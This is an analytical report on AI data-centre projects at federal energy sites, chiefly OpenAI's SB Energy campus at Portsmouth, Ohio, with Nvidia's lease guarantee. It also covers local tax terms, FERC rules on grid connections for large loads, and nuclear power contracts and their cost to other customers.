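The Department of Energy listed 16 possible sites in April 2025, including Los Alamos and the Idaho National Laboratory. Axios traces the idea of using federal sites to Biden's order of that January. The department asked technology companies, power developers and the public for their views, and it wanted data centres to start operating by the end of 2027. In July 2025 it chose Idaho, Oak Ridge, Paducah and Savannah River as the first four sites.

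A site then passes to a private builder in five steps:

1. The department asks companies for proposals, as it did for Savannah River in September 2025.
2. It selects a developer. At Savannah River it picked Amentum, an engineering contractor, in July 2026. Nine days later it announced that the investment firm Brookfield and the power company NextEra would develop Paducah.
3. The two sides negotiate a lease.
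4. Federal and state agencies review the plans for their effects on the environment, safety and security. State regulators may also have to approve the power supply.
5. The developer raises the money and builds, usually in phases.

An announcement can come at any of these steps. MeriTalk reports that the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which runs the Savannah River competition, stressed that choosing Amentum did not mean awarding it a lease.

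Idaho and Oak Ridge seem to be further behind. World Nuclear News' *Amentum selected for Savannah River AI project* (2026) reports that the government requested proposals for all four sites. But WTOP's coverage of the programme at the end of July 2026 mentioned projects only at Portsmouth, Paducah and Savannah River, so the request for proposals is the last firm public step at Idaho and Oak Ridge.

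Portsmouth was on the list of 16 but not among the four. Its project grew out of a $550 billion trade deal between the United States and Japan, according to *Feds announce huge natural gas plant, data center project in southern Ohio* (Donaldson, 2026). The project has nevertheless moved fastest, but its first computing capacity should arrive only in 2028, after the department's original target.

### Whose land the Portsmouth campus will use

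The Portsmouth plant, near Piketon in Pike County, enriched uranium from 1954 to 2001, first for weapons and later also for power reactors. In March 2026, while demolition was still under way, the department announced a 10-gigawatt data centre there. The developer, SB Energy, is controlled by SoftBank, a Japanese investment group that is also a major investor in OpenAI. The plan includes 9.2 gigawatts of gas-fired generation, funded with $33.3 billion from Japan, and $4.2 billion of new transmission built with the utility AEP Ohio. An official told Donaldson that the area's dense transmission network had helped attract SB Energy.

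In April, the Department of Energy's *Special Report Details World's Largest AI Data Center at Portsmouth Site* (2026) placed the data centre on leased land at the federal site. But SB Energy's notice to the federal permitting council, *Portsmouth Data Center*, puts the complex on about 2,700 acres of private land next to the federal site and asks for no help with Energy Department permits. The company's state applications covered a little over 1,000 acres of private land, which it had options to buy, according to Forster's *OpenAI announces plans to lease much of a proposed data center campus* (2026).

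OpenAI (2026) says the campus will use both private land and cleaned-up federal land. The first buildings will probably be on the private land, in which case the department could not use its lease to set conditions for them, such as the model evaluations that Biden wanted from tenants.

The government has other forms of leverage, but they are narrow. The Commerce Department awarded the money from Japan for the gas plants. Construction that would fill streams and wetlands needs a permit from the US Army Corps of Engineers, which can refuse one to protect a wetland but has no authority over what OpenAI trains.

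In June the project joined FAST-41, a federal programme that coordinates agencies' reviews and publishes a timetable for them but does not waive any environmental law. Key reviews are scheduled to finish in late December 2026, according to Data Center Frontier's *PORTS-Pike Takes Shape as an 8-GW AI Infrastructure Model* (2026). In July Ohio's environmental agency found the company's water-quality application incomplete and asked for more information on wetlands, endangered species and alternative designs.

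Power will also arrive in stages. OpenAI expects the first 800 megawatts to run largely on AEP's existing network. The first gas plant now up for approval would add up to about 2 gigawatts, starting in the third quarter of 2028. The developers expect 10 gigawatts of generation to support 8 gigawatts of computing equipment, so a 2-gigawatt plant would support about 1.6 gigawatts. Adding the first 800 megawatts brings the total to about 2.4 gigawatts, or 30% of the computing OpenAI has leased. The rest depends on plants at earlier stages.

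### OpenAI's lease

The lease OpenAI announced on 17 August 2026 covers about 8 IT gigawatts, meaning power for computing equipment alone. That is more than four times what OpenAI had running at the end of 2025. At OpenAI's 2025 ratio of computing to power, the campus would run about 7.3 million H100-equivalents, and newer chips should raise that number.

The agreement consists of 17 leases, according to The Wall Street Journal's *The $5.5 Billion Perk SoftBank’s Data-Center Venture Offered to Land OpenAI*. SB Energy will build, own and operate the data centres, and OpenAI will start paying for capacity only when it is complete. SB Energy and its lenders therefore bear most of the cost of construction delays. After completion, they depend on OpenAI's ability to pay rent for two decades from revenue growth and investors' money.

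That is a large risk for a company of SB Energy's size. In the first half of 2026 it had revenue of $138.7 million and a net loss of $3.21 billion, but a backlog of about $439 billion (Basil, 2026, *SoftBank-backed SB Energy moves closer to public markets with US IPO filing*). Its prospectus, excerpted in Renaissance Capital's *SB Energy* (2026), lists 0.8 IT gigawatts under construction and 8.0 under contract but not yet under construction. The 8.0 gigawatts almost exactly match the size of the Ohio campus. If the backlog is spread evenly over the combined 8.8 gigawatts, the Ohio leases are worth about $400 billion, or $20 billion a year at full size.

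OpenAI also holds warrants, rights to acquire SB Energy shares, that were worth about $5.5 billion in mid-2026. The warrants were part of an earlier deal for a site in Milam County, Texas, rather than the Ohio lease, according to w.media's *SoftBank’s AI infrastructure firm SB Energy files to go public on Nasdaq* (2026). The Wall Street Journal called them a perk to attract OpenAI as a tenant. A guarantee from Nvidia made the Ohio lease possible.

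### What Nvidia guaranteed

Press accounts of the guarantee differ. *NVIDIA Backs OpenAI’s Gigantic 8GW Ohio AI Mega-Campus In Restructured Deal* (Lilly, 2026) describes a guarantee for a 10-gigawatt data centre, with an initial commitment of 4.25 IT gigawatts. *SB Energy heads for IPO* (Mint, 2026) reports that Nvidia is committing $105 billion "in financing" for the project.

According to the quarterly report that Nvidia (2026) filed on 26 August, its guarantees cover leases for about 4.25 IT gigawatts, and it can never owe more than $105 billion under them. Nvidia also has the option to support about 3.8 gigawatts more. In the joint announcement with SB Energy, Nvidia (2026) gave this optional amount as 3.75 gigawatts, which brings the total to the 8 gigawatts that OpenAI leased. The 10-gigawatt figure refers to power generation.

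Nvidia has not lent or spent the $105 billion. It pays only if OpenAI defaults in certain ways, for example by becoming insolvent or failing to pay rent. SB Energy would then look for another tenant or a buyer. If G is the guaranteed minimum value of the affected buildings and R is what SB Energy recovers, Nvidia owes roughly

G − R,

or nothing if R is larger. Suppose the guaranteed value stood at the full $105 billion and SB Energy recovered 60% of it. Nvidia would owe $42 billion.

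The guaranteed value rises as SB Energy completes each of nine construction phases, then falls over each phase's 20-year lease. Nvidia expects the first phase to be completed in its fiscal year 2029, which begins in early 2028. The guarantee also ends if OpenAI obtains a satisfactory credit rating.

OpenAI has agreed to reimburse Nvidia for anything Nvidia pays, but if OpenAI could not pay its rent, it would be unlikely to be able to reimburse Nvidia either. A default would probably come when demand for AI computing was weak, so the buildings would fetch less and Nvidia would also be selling fewer chips. Nvidia could probably still afford the loss, since it earned $118 billion in the six months to July 2026, though part of that came from gains on its investments.

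The guarantee lets lenders who doubt OpenAI rely largely on Nvidia instead. The cap works out at $24.7 billion per IT gigawatt. SB Energy's March estimate of $10 billion for the first 800 megawatts, plus a proportionate share of the gas plants and transmission, comes to about $17 billion per gigawatt. Costs may well rise, and Nvidia says the guarantees do not cover the full cost of the site. But the cap is high enough to explain why SB Energy's co-chief executive, Rich Hossfeld, said Nvidia's involvement helped "unlock things like investment-grade financing".

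### What Nvidia gets in return

In exchange, the campus will use only Nvidia's AI computing equipment, with limited exceptions. A Brookfield spokesperson told WTOP that about 70% of the $100 billion at Paducah would pay for servers, chips and other equipment, or roughly $39 billion per gigawatt. As a rough estimate, the same rate would mean $165 billion of equipment for the guaranteed part of the Ohio campus and $310 billion for the whole campus. Other companies would supply some of it, but OpenAI would probably replace its chips several times in 20 years, which would add to Nvidia's sales.

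The arrangement shuts AMD out of one of the largest planned AI sites. OpenAI agreed in 2025 to buy six gigawatts of AMD's chips and will have to install them elsewhere. It also cannot bargain by threatening to fill the next Ohio building with a competitor's hardware.

Nvidia has influence over the campus beyond the choice of chips. According to the form of guaranty attached to its filing, the landlord would sign the lease "if and only if" Nvidia signed the guaranty. After a default, Nvidia could take over a lease or help find a new tenant, so it might decide who used the computing.

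Nvidia can also affect how quickly the second half of the campus goes ahead. If it does not use its option to guarantee that half, OpenAI must find another guarantor, according to SiliconANGLE's *SoftBank’s SB Energy AI infrastructure unit files to go public* (2026). A rival chip designer might agree to be the guarantor if it could sell chips there in return. Nvidia and OpenAI both describe the exclusivity as covering the whole site, but neither has said publicly whether it would still apply if another company guaranteed the second half.

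Nvidia also agreed in August to invest $1.5 billion in the landlord, SB Energy, and committed another $1.5 billion to buy shares when the company goes public. Basil notes growing concern about such circular deals, in which a supplier finances its own customers. The Information's *SB Energy Considers Waiting Until December or Later for an IPO* reports that the listing could slip into next year, which would delay the money SB Energy hoped to raise from it.

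### Pike County's terms

Local government controls another input, the tax treatment of the buildings. On 18 November 2026, Pike County's commissioners approved a non-binding term sheet with SB Energy. The presiding commissioner said that it had been finished at 1:30 that morning and that the board was seeing all of it for the first time (Salley, 2026, *Finalized at 1:30 a.m., approved the same day*).

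The term sheet, published by Pike County (2026), allows for up to 17 data centre buildings. Each would be exempt from property tax for 15 years. In return, SB Energy would pay the county, schools and other local bodies $120 million by September 2029, plus about $5.41 million a year for each operating building. At full size this comes to

$120 million + (17 buildings × 15 years × $5.41 million) ≈ $1.5 billion.

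The county gets the full sum only if SB Energy builds everything. Each building would hold an average of about 470 megawatts of computing, so the first 800 megawatts would need about two buildings. If construction stopped after those two, the payments would total about $282 million.

It is hard to tell whether this is a good price for the exemption. SB Energy estimated in March that two buildings would cost $10 billion. The payments would average $9.4 million per building each year, or about 0.19% of a building's cost. That rate is low for a property tax, but some of the $10 billion would pay for equipment that may not be taxable.

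Two other large sums in the term sheet are less certain:

- SB Energy would pay $300 million up front, in three instalments as it financed the first, third and fifth buildings. This depends on a new county port authority exempting construction materials from sales tax.
- SB Energy would guarantee local sales tax revenue of $100 million to $150 million a year at full size. The conditions depend on its talks with the state of Ohio.

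According to *Pike County Residents Pack Waverly Meeting Over Data Center Term Sheet* (Tackett, 2026), the county's lawyer, John Oberle, told a public meeting on 24 November that the higher figure, $150 million, was a guaranteed minimum. He also said that nothing had been decided. Commissioners can still change any of the terms before they sign a final agreement.

### Paducah and Savannah River

Paducah is a more conventional property development. Brookfield will develop and operate the 1.8-gigawatt campus, while NextEra will build and own the gas plants and up to 2.6 gigawatts of battery storage. Two local electricity cooperatives are to supply the power.

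The main difference from Portsmouth is that Brookfield had not named a tenant when the department announced the project. It was still talking to possible users, so the $100 billion is a forecast that includes some $70 billion of equipment for customers it had yet to sign. A frontier developer could take the whole campus, or Brookfield could divide it among smaller developers. The department's announcement does not mention any rule on how the campus should be allocated.

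Savannah River is at an earlier stage but has a plan for nuclear power. Amentum, in partnership with the data centre company DC BLOX, proposes a 1-gigawatt data centre with about 2 gigawatts of on-site generation, starting with gas and moving to advanced reactors later. The government made plutonium and tritium for nuclear weapons there and still manages nuclear materials on the site, so the security review may be more demanding than at the two former enrichment plants.

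| | Portsmouth | Paducah | Savannah River |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | SB Energy | Brookfield and NextEra | Amentum |
| Planned size | 8 IT gigawatts | 1.8 gigawatts | 1 gigawatt |
| Main power source | Gas | Gas and batteries | Gas, then nuclear |
| Tenant | OpenAI | None named by July 2026 | None named by July 2026 |
| Stage | Leases signed with OpenAI, permits under review | Developers selected, state approval pending | Lease under negotiation |
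| Timing | First 800 megawatts in 2028, complete in 2032 | Complete in 2031 | No date announced |

### Local objections and the replies

Residents near Portsmouth have lived beside a contaminated site for decades, and many doubt assurances about a new project there. At the meeting on 24 November, they spoke for more than three and a half hours about polluted land, illness in their families, water, noise and their homes. Vina Colley, a former electrician at the plant who leads a residents' safety group, urged the commissioners to secure protections while they still could. In reply, Oberle promised "short-term pain for long-term gain". He addressed jobs and money, but not who would test the soil or pay if construction disturbed old contamination, questions that only a final contract can settle.

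The statewide group Conserve Ohio wants to limit data centres to 25 megawatts. The Portsmouth plan is 320 times that size. The group's volunteer attorney, Nick Owens, objects mainly to emissions from the gas plants. WCPO's *Federal officials tout $33B energy investment, massive data center in Southern Ohio* features Owens and cites a poll of 1,000 likely Ohio voters in which 75% opposed building data centres in their own community.

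Tim Walsh, the assistant energy secretary responsible for the sites, had told Donaldson in March that he had heard nothing negative from local people. He later responded to the project's critics by saying that the developer would pay for all the power and infrastructure and that no public dollars were involved. The claim about public dollars is probably true of federal spending on the data centre itself, since none is expected according to SB Energy's permitting notice. It is too broad for the whole project, because the US government directed Japanese investment to the gas plants and Pike County would give up property tax for 15 years.

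OpenAI says the cooling system will recirculate its water, so daily use should be similar to that of an office building with the same number of people. It has promised to publish the expected water use once the design is final, and to report each year on water, energy and local hiring. OpenAI and SB Energy have each pledged $40 million for community projects. Supporters such as state senator Shane Wilkin point out that the area has struggled economically and needs the work. OpenAI expects 2,500 permanent jobs, and the county's term sheet lists their average salary as about $110,000.

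At Paducah, a new group called Protect McCracken County complains that nobody has independently studied the project's effect on a river that supplies drinking water to 5 million people downstream. Byron Gary, an attorney at the Kentucky Resources Council, wants any building on polluted ground or pumping of groundwater done carefully, and fears that the department will find ways around environmental permits.

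The department replies that cleanup will continue during redevelopment. It expects the cleanup to last until 2065, more than 30 years after the campus is complete, and to cost about $17 billion. The department will therefore be responsible for both the success of the campus and the pollution beneath it.

### What the government keeps

The public terms of the projects give the government much less than private builders and tenants receive:

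| Site | Government gives | Government gets | Claim on computing | Say over its use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portsmouth | Federal land, coordinated permits, Japanese funds for gas plants | Redevelopment, jobs, surplus power for the grid | None announced | None announced |
| Paducah | Land with transmission, water and fibre-optic links | Redevelopment, jobs, surplus power for the grid | None announced | None announced |
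| Savannah River | Land under a phased lease, if talks succeed | More power for the region, on-site generation | Still negotiable | Still negotiable |
| Idaho and Oak Ridge | Land offered to bidders | Nothing yet | Undecided | Undecided |

The department does not appear to have published its lease with SB Energy, so the lease may contain undisclosed terms on rent, security or access. AP reported that the department said in March the Portsmouth project would support research on fusion, quantum computing and national security. OpenAI has since leased essentially all the computing capacity, so federal scientists would need OpenAI's agreement to use any of it, unless the department's lease with SB Energy gives them that right.

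OpenAI has made the clearest promise of computing for the public. It is offering Ohio's 844,000 eligible college students $100 each in credits for Codex, its coding tool. The credits cover one academic year and do not depend on the campus, which will open later.

Reserving one percent of the Portsmouth campus for researchers would give them space and power for about 73,000 H100-equivalents, seven times as many as Lux has. At the rent estimated above, they would cost about $200 million a year to house and power, not including the price of the chips. The department could ask for a similar share at Savannah River, where it has not yet signed a lease, or offer Idaho and Oak Ridge to bidders on the same terms.

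How much the Department of Energy can demand from a developer in return for federal land depends on the developer's alternatives. SB Energy had options on more than 1,000 acres of private land beside the Portsmouth site, with access to much of the same grid. If the department had demanded computing time, SB Energy could have started building on the private land instead. The department can bargain harder where it controls something that private land lacks, such as the authority to approve reactors on its own sites.

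## Grid connections and dedicated power plants

A data centre builder with land beside a strong transmission line still needs someone to agree to supply the power. The common complaint that this stage favours the largest buyers is fair for very large sites, because those buyers can contract for whole nuclear plants and reserve gas turbines years ahead. Below about 50 megawatts their advantage is much smaller, and some rules now before federal regulators would treat small sites better than large ones.

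### How a data centre gets connected

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates transmission across state lines. State regulators control retail service and decide how households and businesses share its cost. Regional grid operators run much of the network, and the largest of them, PJM Interconnection, covers 13 states from New Jersey to Illinois. In its 2025 forecast, PJM projected that peak demand would grow by 32 gigawatts between 2024 and 2030, with data centres accounting for 30 gigawatts of the increase.

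FERC's *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026) describes how PJM and its utilities handle a large new customer. In outline:

1. The developer applies to the local transmission owner, usually a utility, and states how much power it needs and when.
2. Engineers study whether existing lines and transformers can carry the load, and whether sudden swings in the data centre's demand could disturb the voltage. PJM checks the effect on the wider grid.
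3. The study produces a list of upgrades, with estimates of cost and construction time.
4. The utility assigns the cost of each upgrade under rules that FERC and the states approve.
5. The utility builds the upgrades and connects the site, and the data centre raises its demand in stages as it installs chips.

FERC thinks the study should take no more than 60 to 90 days. Building the upgrades takes far longer. Devices that let existing lines carry more power often take one to three years to install, and a new high-voltage line can take a decade.

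New power plants wait in a separate queue, and PJM studies them in batches. Customers have no single queue because each transmission owner runs its own process, so a developer can apply to several utilities for the same data centre and build only where it gets an answer first. Each abandoned application wastes engineers' time and may lead a utility to plan lines that nobody needs. FERC wants application fees and financial commitments that grow as a project advances.

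The fees themselves are no obstacle to a small builder, since a 50-megawatt AI data centre costs billions. The Southwest Power Pool (SPP), which runs the grid across much of the Great Plains, charges a $10,000 application fee and takes a $100,000 deposit for its main study, plus $200,000 if the project needs a more detailed one.

Who pays for grid upgrades depends partly on how a data centre gets its power. A customer that applies to PJM directly for transmission service must pay for all the upgrades it requires. But many data centres buy from a utility that already has service, and everyone in that utility's zone then pays for its local upgrades through their rates. For large regional lines, PJM divides half the cost among zones by their share of peak demand and the other half by their expected use of the line. Buckeye Power, which supplies rural cooperatives in Ohio, told FERC that about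 10 gigawatts of demand growth in one Virginia zone, mostly from data centres, had led to roughly $12 billion of transmission spending across PJM.

### Why early power is worth more than cheap power

The Paducah campus in Kentucky gives a rough idea of what a builder can afford. It is to cost more than $100 billion for 1.8 gigawatts, or about $56 billion per gigawatt. Spread over five years, that is $11 billion a year. One gigawatt running all year uses 8.76 million megawatt-hours, so if the price of power doubled from $50 to $100 per megawatt-hour, the builder would pay an extra

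8.76 million × $50 ≈ $0.44 billion a year,

or about 4% of the yearly capital cost.

The calculation leaves out interest and assumes that the site draws full power every hour, both of which make electricity look more important than it is. It also writes off the buildings in five years, which makes electricity look less important. If the servers and other equipment, which take 70% of the money, last five years and everything else lasts twenty, the capital cost falls to $8.6 billion a year and the extra power bill comes to 5% of it. The Department of Energy seems to include the gas plants and batteries in the $100 billion, so some of the cost of power is counted twice. None of these corrections changes the result much.

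Delay is far more expensive. Equipment worth $39 billion per gigawatt loses about $650 million of its value each month over a five-year life, whether or not it is switched on. One idle month therefore costs more than a whole year of paying double for electricity. If a builder with chips in hand could get power a year earlier by signing a 20-year contract, it could afford to pay up to

(12 × $650 million) ÷ (20 × 8.76 million) ≈ $45 per megawatt-hour

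more than the going rate for the full 20 years.

A careful builder would not buy the chips until it had a date for the power, so waiting would lose it only the profit it could have made, but that is still a lot. A gigawatt of computing equipment contains about 480,000 GB200 chips, which would have rented for roughly $14 billion a year at August 2025 prices. A 10% profit on one year's rent would cover the extra $50 per megawatt-hour for three years.

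The same calculation applies to a 20-megawatt site at a smaller scale, so a small builder has as much reason as a large one to pay for speed and can afford the same price per megawatt-hour. It is at a disadvantage when the seller wants a long commitment. Google has agreed to buy the output of 890 megawatts of nuclear upgrades for 20 years. The price is not public, but at $80 per megawatt-hour the contract would be worth about $12.5 billion. Few companies could persuade a power plant's lenders that they will still be paying in 2050.

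### On-site gas

The most direct way round a slow grid connection is to build a power plant behind the meter. Gas is the usual fuel because gas plants are quick to build once the turbines arrive, as xAI showed in Memphis.

The difficulty is getting gas turbines. GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries make most of the world's large ones, and buyers pay a deposit to reserve a production slot. GE Vernova ended 2025 with orders and reservations for 83 gigawatts, roughly four years of output at the rate of about 20 gigawatts a year it planned to reach in mid-2026. Plans for the Portsmouth campus in Ohio alone include 9.2 gigawatts of gas generation, equal to nearly half a year of GE Vernova's output at that rate.

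Size helps here because a large buyer can reserve slots before it has settled on a site. It can also afford the plant. The Japanese funding for Portsmouth's gas plants works out at $3.6 billion per gigawatt, about 6% of total spending per gigawatt at Paducah. A small site's one advantage is that it can run on several piston engines or small turbines, which more manufacturers make, though they usually burn more fuel per unit of electricity.

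Most sites with their own power plant still want a grid connection as backup, and this has caused a dispute about charges. Under PJM's present rules, a customer can subtract its own plant's output from its consumption. A data centre that needs 300 megawatts and generates 300 can therefore count as needing nothing from the grid, although PJM may suddenly have to supply all 300 if the plant trips. In November 2026 PJM proposed to limit the subtraction to 50 megawatts, with exemptions for some existing contracts, according to Holland & Knight's *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders* (2026). A 40-megawatt data centre could go on as before, but a gigawatt campus would have to arrange grid service for nearly all the power it uses.

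### Moving in next to an existing plant

A builder can avoid the wait for turbines by connecting to a plant that is already running. In 2024 Amazon bought a data centre campus beside Talen Energy's Susquehanna nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, with the right to take up to 960 megawatts directly from the plant. Other utilities objected that the campus would still depend on the grid for backup and stability without paying its share, and that the region would lose a large plant it had counted on. That November FERC rejected an agreement that would have raised the direct supply from 300 to 480 megawatts.

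Other companies wanted similar arrangements, which PJM's rules did not clearly cover. Akin Gump's *FERC Clears the Way for Co-Location* lists the points in dispute: whether FERC had jurisdiction, what grid charges these customers should pay, and whether the region would have enough power left.

In December 2025 FERC ruled that PJM's terms were too unclear to be lawful and ordered PJM to offer new kinds of service. A data centre beside a plant could buy a fixed amount of firm grid power and rely on the plant for the rest, or accept power that PJM may interrupt. It could also take interruptible power until the upgrades are finished, then move to full service.

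FERC bars owners of existing plants from withdrawing capacity from the grid until every upgrade needed to replace it is in service, and the owners must pay for those upgrades, according to JD Supra's *FERC Directs PJM to Facilitate Faster Integration of Large Electric Loads*. A data centre beside an old reactor may therefore wait almost as long as one that needs a new line. The order is less restrictive for a builder that brings a new plant, because nobody was relying on that plant's power.

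A company that owns several plants may also be able to transfer grid rights from one to another, which a company with a single plant cannot do. In June 2026 FERC let Constellation, the largest US nuclear operator, transfer 760 megawatts of grid rights from a plant in Philadelphia to the reactor it is restarting at Three Mile Island (World Nuclear News' *NRC and FERC boosts for Crane Clean Energy Center project* (2026)).

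### Agreeing to be switched off

Grids are built to meet extreme demand that occurs for only a few hours each year. A data centre that can cut its use in those hours may not need grid upgrades. In the opinion piece *What data center developers need to know about FERC's large load directives*, Savalia (2026), an electrical engineer, predicts that customers who come prepared to make these cuts will get power faster.

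For most AI sites, accepting occasional shutdowns in exchange for an earlier grid connection looks worthwhile. If a one-gigawatt data centre shut down for 100 hours a year, it would waste about 1% of its capital, or $127 million, which is less than the cost of a week's delay with all its equipment idle. Operators can pause a training run and resume it from a saved copy. They cannot easily pause a service that customers are using, but they can switch to batteries or move the work to another site, which is much easier for a company with many sites.

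SPP already offers interruptible service for up to seven years while a large customer waits for its upgrades. It is also proposing a version for places that need no upgrades, which would cut customers off whenever the local price passed $25 per megawatt-hour. That is a low price, so interruptions would be frequent, and few AI companies would accept them. PJM's proposed terms would require a customer to cut its demand within five minutes of an instruction. A customer would lose the service for 120 days after one failure and permanently after a second.

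### FERC's decisions as they stand

In October 2025 Energy Secretary Wright asked FERC to consider national rules for connecting customers above 20 megawatts. He suggested faster studies for flexible customers and having customers pay the full cost of upgrades, according to FERC's *Docket No. RM26-4-000*. In June 2026 FERC instead issued separate orders to six grid operators, telling each to defend its existing rules or propose better ones. Willkie's *FERC Directs Grid Operators to Reform Procedures for Large Loads* (2026) notes that this method has worked well before and limits the risk of lawsuits. The orders do not cover most of Texas, whose grid is largely outside FERC's authority.

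| FERC decision | Subject | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Data centres beside power plants in PJM | PJM wants to start the new services on 16 March 2027 |
| January and June 2026 | SPP's large-customer studies and interruptible service | Accepted |
| June 2026 | Large customers in six regions | All six operators have filed proposals |
| September 2026 | PJM's emergency purchase of new capacity | Suspended until 28 February 2027 |
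| October 2026 | PJM's register of large customers | Accepted |
| October 2026 | PJM's "bring your own capacity" and curtailment plan | Rejected |

The October rejection matters most for the balance between large and small builders. PJM had wanted new large customers either to bring enough new generation to cover their demand or to accept being cut off before an emergency. T&D World's *Largest US Grid Operator PJM Triggers ‘Maximum Gen Alert’* reports that FERC found the curtailment plan would "intrude on state jurisdiction over retail rates" and seemed to discriminate against large customers. The rule would have most helped companies able to finance a power plant. Without it, newcomers to PJM do not have to build or sponsor a plant to get a connection.

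FERC commissioner David Rosner still thinks data centres without critical functions should lose power before ordinary customers do, but he wants state regulators to write the rules (Fox 32 Chicago's *Feds reject parts of plan aimed at protecting Chicago electricity customers*). New England's grid operator has proposed requiring customers who want firm service to bring new supply, so FERC will have to consider a similar idea again.

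PJM has also proposed to study new customers and new power plants together in a 12-month process. The Vanguard USA's *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC* (2026) reports that PJM expects to take the first applications in late November 2027. The first results would come near the end of 2028, and construction would follow.

Some of the proposals favour small sites. Under SPP's, the region would pay for each new connection's upgrades up to $500,000 per megawatt or $25 million, whichever is less, and the customer would pay the rest. The two limits are equal for a 50-megawatt site. If upgrades cost $1.2 million per megawatt, the rate implied by Buckeye's figures, the region would pay 42% of that site's bill but only 2% of a one-gigawatt site's. A large builder might pay less by dividing its campus among several connection points, if SPP allowed it.

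Holland & Knight expects builders in most regions to have to put up more cash and credit earlier, and to remain liable if a project shrinks or fails. A hyperscaler can guarantee these commitments from its own balance sheet, while a startup has to find a bank or supplier to guarantee them.

### Contracts for existing reactors

Four companies have signed most of the large contracts for power from existing American reactors.

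| Buyer and plant | Megawatts | Delivery | New supply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, Perry and Davis-Besse (Vistra) | 2,176 | From late 2026, for 20 years | No |
| Meta, upgrades at three Vistra plants | 433 | Complete by 2034 | Yes |
| Meta, Clinton (Constellation) | 1,121 | From 2027, for 20 years | No, apart from a 30 MW upgrade |
| Microsoft, Crane (Constellation) | 835 | From 2027, for 20 years | Yes, a restart |
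| Google, Duane Arnold (NextEra) | 615 | From 2029 | Yes, a restart |
| Google, upgrades at Constellation plants | 890 | 2028 to 2032 | Yes |
| Google, Constellation's other plants | 2,700 | 15 years | No |
| Amazon, Susquehanna (Talen) | up to 1,920 | In full by 2032, to 2042 | No |

These contracts cover about 10.7 gigawatts, of which only 2.8 gigawatts, or 26%, is new capacity. The Vanguard USA's *Google backs 890 MW nuclear uprates, DOE offers Vistra $4.2B* also separates new from existing capacity in Google's October 2026 deal, in which the 2,700-megawatt part adds none. Clinton is harder to classify because, according to POWER, Meta's contract will keep the plant running beyond 2027. If the plant would otherwise have closed, the contracts preserve or add 3.9 gigawatts, or 36% of the total.

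Most of the new supply will not be available soon. Vistra is due to apply for permission for its reactor upgrades, or "uprates", only between 2029 and 2032. Uprates replace turbines, steam generators and controls so that a reactor can produce more electricity. The Crane restart, at the undamaged unit of Three Mile Island, is further along. World Nuclear News' *NRC completes environmental review of Crane restart* (2026) reports that federal agencies found no significant environmental impact. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission still has to approve the loading of fuel, according to Tom's Hardware's *US restarts three shut-down nuclear reactors to feed AI data centers*.

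Cheap federal credit also supports plants whose output the largest technology companies have already reserved. The Department of Energy is lending up to $4.4 billion to restart Crane, Duane Arnold and Michigan's Palisades plant, according to Arab News' *US is reviving shuttered nuclear plants to meet growing electricity demand*. The department has conditionally offered Vistra another $4.2 billion. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists objects that the money should go towards making these old plants safer, because engineers designed them for the weather of fifty years ago.

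A data centre that contracts for a reactor's power usually still needs its own grid connection. Perry and Davis-Besse will continue to supply the public grid, and Meta's data centres need their own lines and transformers. Amazon's contract now works the same way, because Amazon and Talen agreed in 2025 to replace the direct connection at Susquehanna with delivery over the grid. The buyers get an agreed price for many years and a claim to carbon-free power.

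Smaller companies can still buy electricity from the same grid, though the price may rise. They lose the chance to sign long contracts with reactors whose output is already committed to other buyers. They would be harmed more if regulators gave priority to customers who bring new supply, because few reactors are left to restart and the large companies have contracted for many of the uprates. Google and Constellation presented their deal as a response to PJM's proposal for such a rule. FERC rejected the proposal three days later.

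### Who pays when demand grows

Every year or so PJM holds an auction in which power plants promise to be available in a future year. The price of that promise was about $29 per megawatt per day for the year to May 2025. It rose to $270 for the next year and then reached a legal limit of about $330 in two auctions running. Reuters' *Google signs massive 3.6-GW power deal with Constellation Energy in US* attributes the rise largely to data centres. For each kilowatt that a customer draws at peak times, it adds

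($329 − $29) × 365 ÷ 1,000 ≈ $110 a year.

A household that draws two kilowatts at the peak would pay about $18 a month more if its utility bought everything at auction and passed on the whole cost. Many utilities own plants or have older contracts, so the average increase is smaller.

PJM's independent market monitor estimates that existing and expected data centres account for $23.1 billion of the $47.2 billion total over the three auctions up to the one for 2027/28. It reached this figure by rerunning the auctions without the data centres. On that estimate, they add roughly $10 a month to the household's capacity charge. Plant closures and changes in how PJM rates each plant's reliability also raised prices. The monitor's method cannot cleanly separate these effects from that of data centres, because each raises prices more when capacity is short.

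The companies point to evidence of the opposite. A grid has large fixed costs, so a new customer that pays more than it adds to those costs reduces what others have to pay. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the Brattle Group, a consultancy, found that electricity prices tended to rise less from 2019 to 2024 in states where demand grew faster. Corio (2026), in *Why we're backing America's existing nuclear plants*, puts the benefit to customers from Google's agreement with Georgia Power at about $900 million and writes that other customers will bear none of the cost of the Constellation uprates.

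Both findings can be true, since extra demand spreads fixed costs when a grid has spare capacity and raises prices when it does not. PJM now has no spare capacity, as its July 2026 auction for 2028/29 fell 6,831 megawatts short of what the grid needs for reliability. The market monitor's evidence is therefore a better guide to PJM today than the national study. Google may be right that nobody else will pay for its uprates, but until they are running, its data centres add to the demand that sets everyone's price.

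PJM's planned emergency purchase is meant to fill the gap. National Law Review's *FERC Suspends PJM’s Reliability Backstop Auction* (2026) reports that FERC approved a limit of $555 per megawatt per day on the average price, with contracts of up to 15 years. The full amount would cost at most

6,831 × $555 × 365 ≈ $1.4 billion a year.

FERC has not yet settled who should pay. If the 67 million people PJM serves shared the purchase equally, each would pay about $21 a year. Charging it to the 30 gigawatts of new data centres instead would cost them $46 million per gigawatt a year, less than 0.5% of Paducah's yearly capital cost. Paying for all the transmission upgrades, at Buckeye's $1.2 billion per gigawatt, would add only about 2% to a data centre's construction cost.

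The companies could therefore pay these costs themselves without building noticeably less, and most of the largest have pledged to pay them. Whether they do depends on state regulators, who set retail rates. FERC wants grid operators to publish which upgrades large customers caused, so that states can charge those customers for them.

### Whether power is what holds builders back

Some evidence suggests that chips are scarcer than electricity. Memory makers sold out their production a year ahead, while xAI obtained 140 megawatts in four months. If only power were short, unsold chips would pile up and their makers would cut prices, but there is no sign of this in Nvidia's sales.

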